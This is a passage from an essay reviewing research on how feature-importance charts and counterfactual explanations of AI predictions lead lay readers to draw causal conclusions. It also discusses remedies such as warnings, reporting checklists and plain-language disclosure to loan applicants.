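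Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested beliefs about the world directly. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. For each of nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive clothes and an office plant, participants rated to what extent they expected people with it to earn more and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom.

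One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also read explanations, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations made people more willing to recommend the factors to Tom, but did not significantly change how well they thought the factors predicted salary. So the explanations seem to have specifically affected beliefs about causes. The effect was fairly small but recurred in a second experiment with 271 people.

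Tešić and Hahn made up these explanations, and each implied that the factor would help. An importance chart doesn't describe a change that would improve the result, so it could affect causal beliefs less.

Experiments in which people see a feature importance chart and then answer questions about causes in the world are hard to find. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers evaluate explanations mostly with computed metrics and less often with user studies of any kind. The closest evidence is about other ways people overinterpret these charts.

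In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of simple, transparent models. Participants judged one statement about something the explanation showed and another about something it left open. They understood feature importance better than counterfactual explanations, but they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from it, and those who drew them were overconfident. The explanations were faithful to the models, so the mistakes can't be due to the unfaithfulness that Rudin objects to in post-hoc explanations.

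In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the sign and size of a feature's contribution to show which way they should change it. Bilodeau and colleagues warned about this misreading.

In a pilot study for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) noticed that people relied on their own ideas about labels such as "crime rate" instead of reading the LIME or SHAP chart. So they renamed the features F1 to F5 for the main study, which had 46 participants. This was sensible for testing whether people could read the charts, but people have no beliefs about what a feature called F3 causes. A direct test of causal reading would need to keep the names. It could use the simulated subscription business from SHAP's documentation, where the true effects are known, and ask people whether they would spend more on advertising after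 seeing the chart.

### Remedies

Rudin's suggestion to call many explanations "summaries of predictions" would remove one reason to read them causally, but other words, such as "influential", also suggest causation. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends SHAP and cites a study of intensive-care patients in which sedative use was among the "most influential predictors". Doctors may simply give more sedatives to sicker patients, and readers wouldn't learn that from seeing the chart called a summary.

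There is better evidence for explicit warnings. In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told some participants that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations were not about what causes higher salaries. Those participants' willingness to recommend the factors fell to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. But the warning had a page to itself, and participants saw a reminder before they answered the questions. A sentence in a paper's discussion section or in software documentation is much easier to miss. A general warning also doesn't identify which factors are causes, so participants still had to work out for themselves that a degree was more likely than an office plant to raise Tom's salary.

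Wan and colleagues also recommend training decision-makers in how the algorithm works and showing them features alongside real outcomes. Seeing the outcomes could improve people's predictions, but it would teach them only associations. A counsellor who saw that people on a subsidy often stayed unemployed would still not know whether the subsidy was the cause.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for researchers. It covers the model and the output being explained, the feature definitions, the baseline, the rule for absent features, the sampling, the method's mathematical guarantees, the approximation error, two kinds of test, and the known ways the method can fail. The checklist would make attributions much easier to reproduce and compare, but it would do less to prevent causal misreadings, which come up only under the last item. In their example, a credit model explained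 with SHAP, they fill in that item with a warning about correlated features and don't mention causality. Researchers could also report, as an eleventh item, whether each conclusion is about the model or the world and, if it is about the world, what evidence supports it.

Stating the rule for absent features helps experts, but a loan applicant would probably need it explained in plain language. Under the marginal rule, a lender could tell her that it replaced her income with other applicants' incomes, in combination with various other answers on her form, and averaged the change in the prediction. This wording is clumsy, but it makes clear that the lender changed entries on a form and not anyone's actual income.

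Most of the organisations in the 2020 interviews withheld scores from the people affected, which prevents those people from misreading them. Loan officers can still misread the scores, and they were already using feature importance in one of the cases that Bhatt and colleagues describe. Withholding scores also leaves applicants with less information for challenging a decision or improving their chances. Eight of the ten people Hoque and Mueller interviewed while designing their tool said they repeatedly changed their answers in automated systems to get a better decision.

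A lender could instead tell a refused applicant about a change that would have reversed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt. But that statement has the same form as the ones that led people to recommend an office plant, so the lender should add that the change would affect its decision but might not make the applicant more likely to repay.
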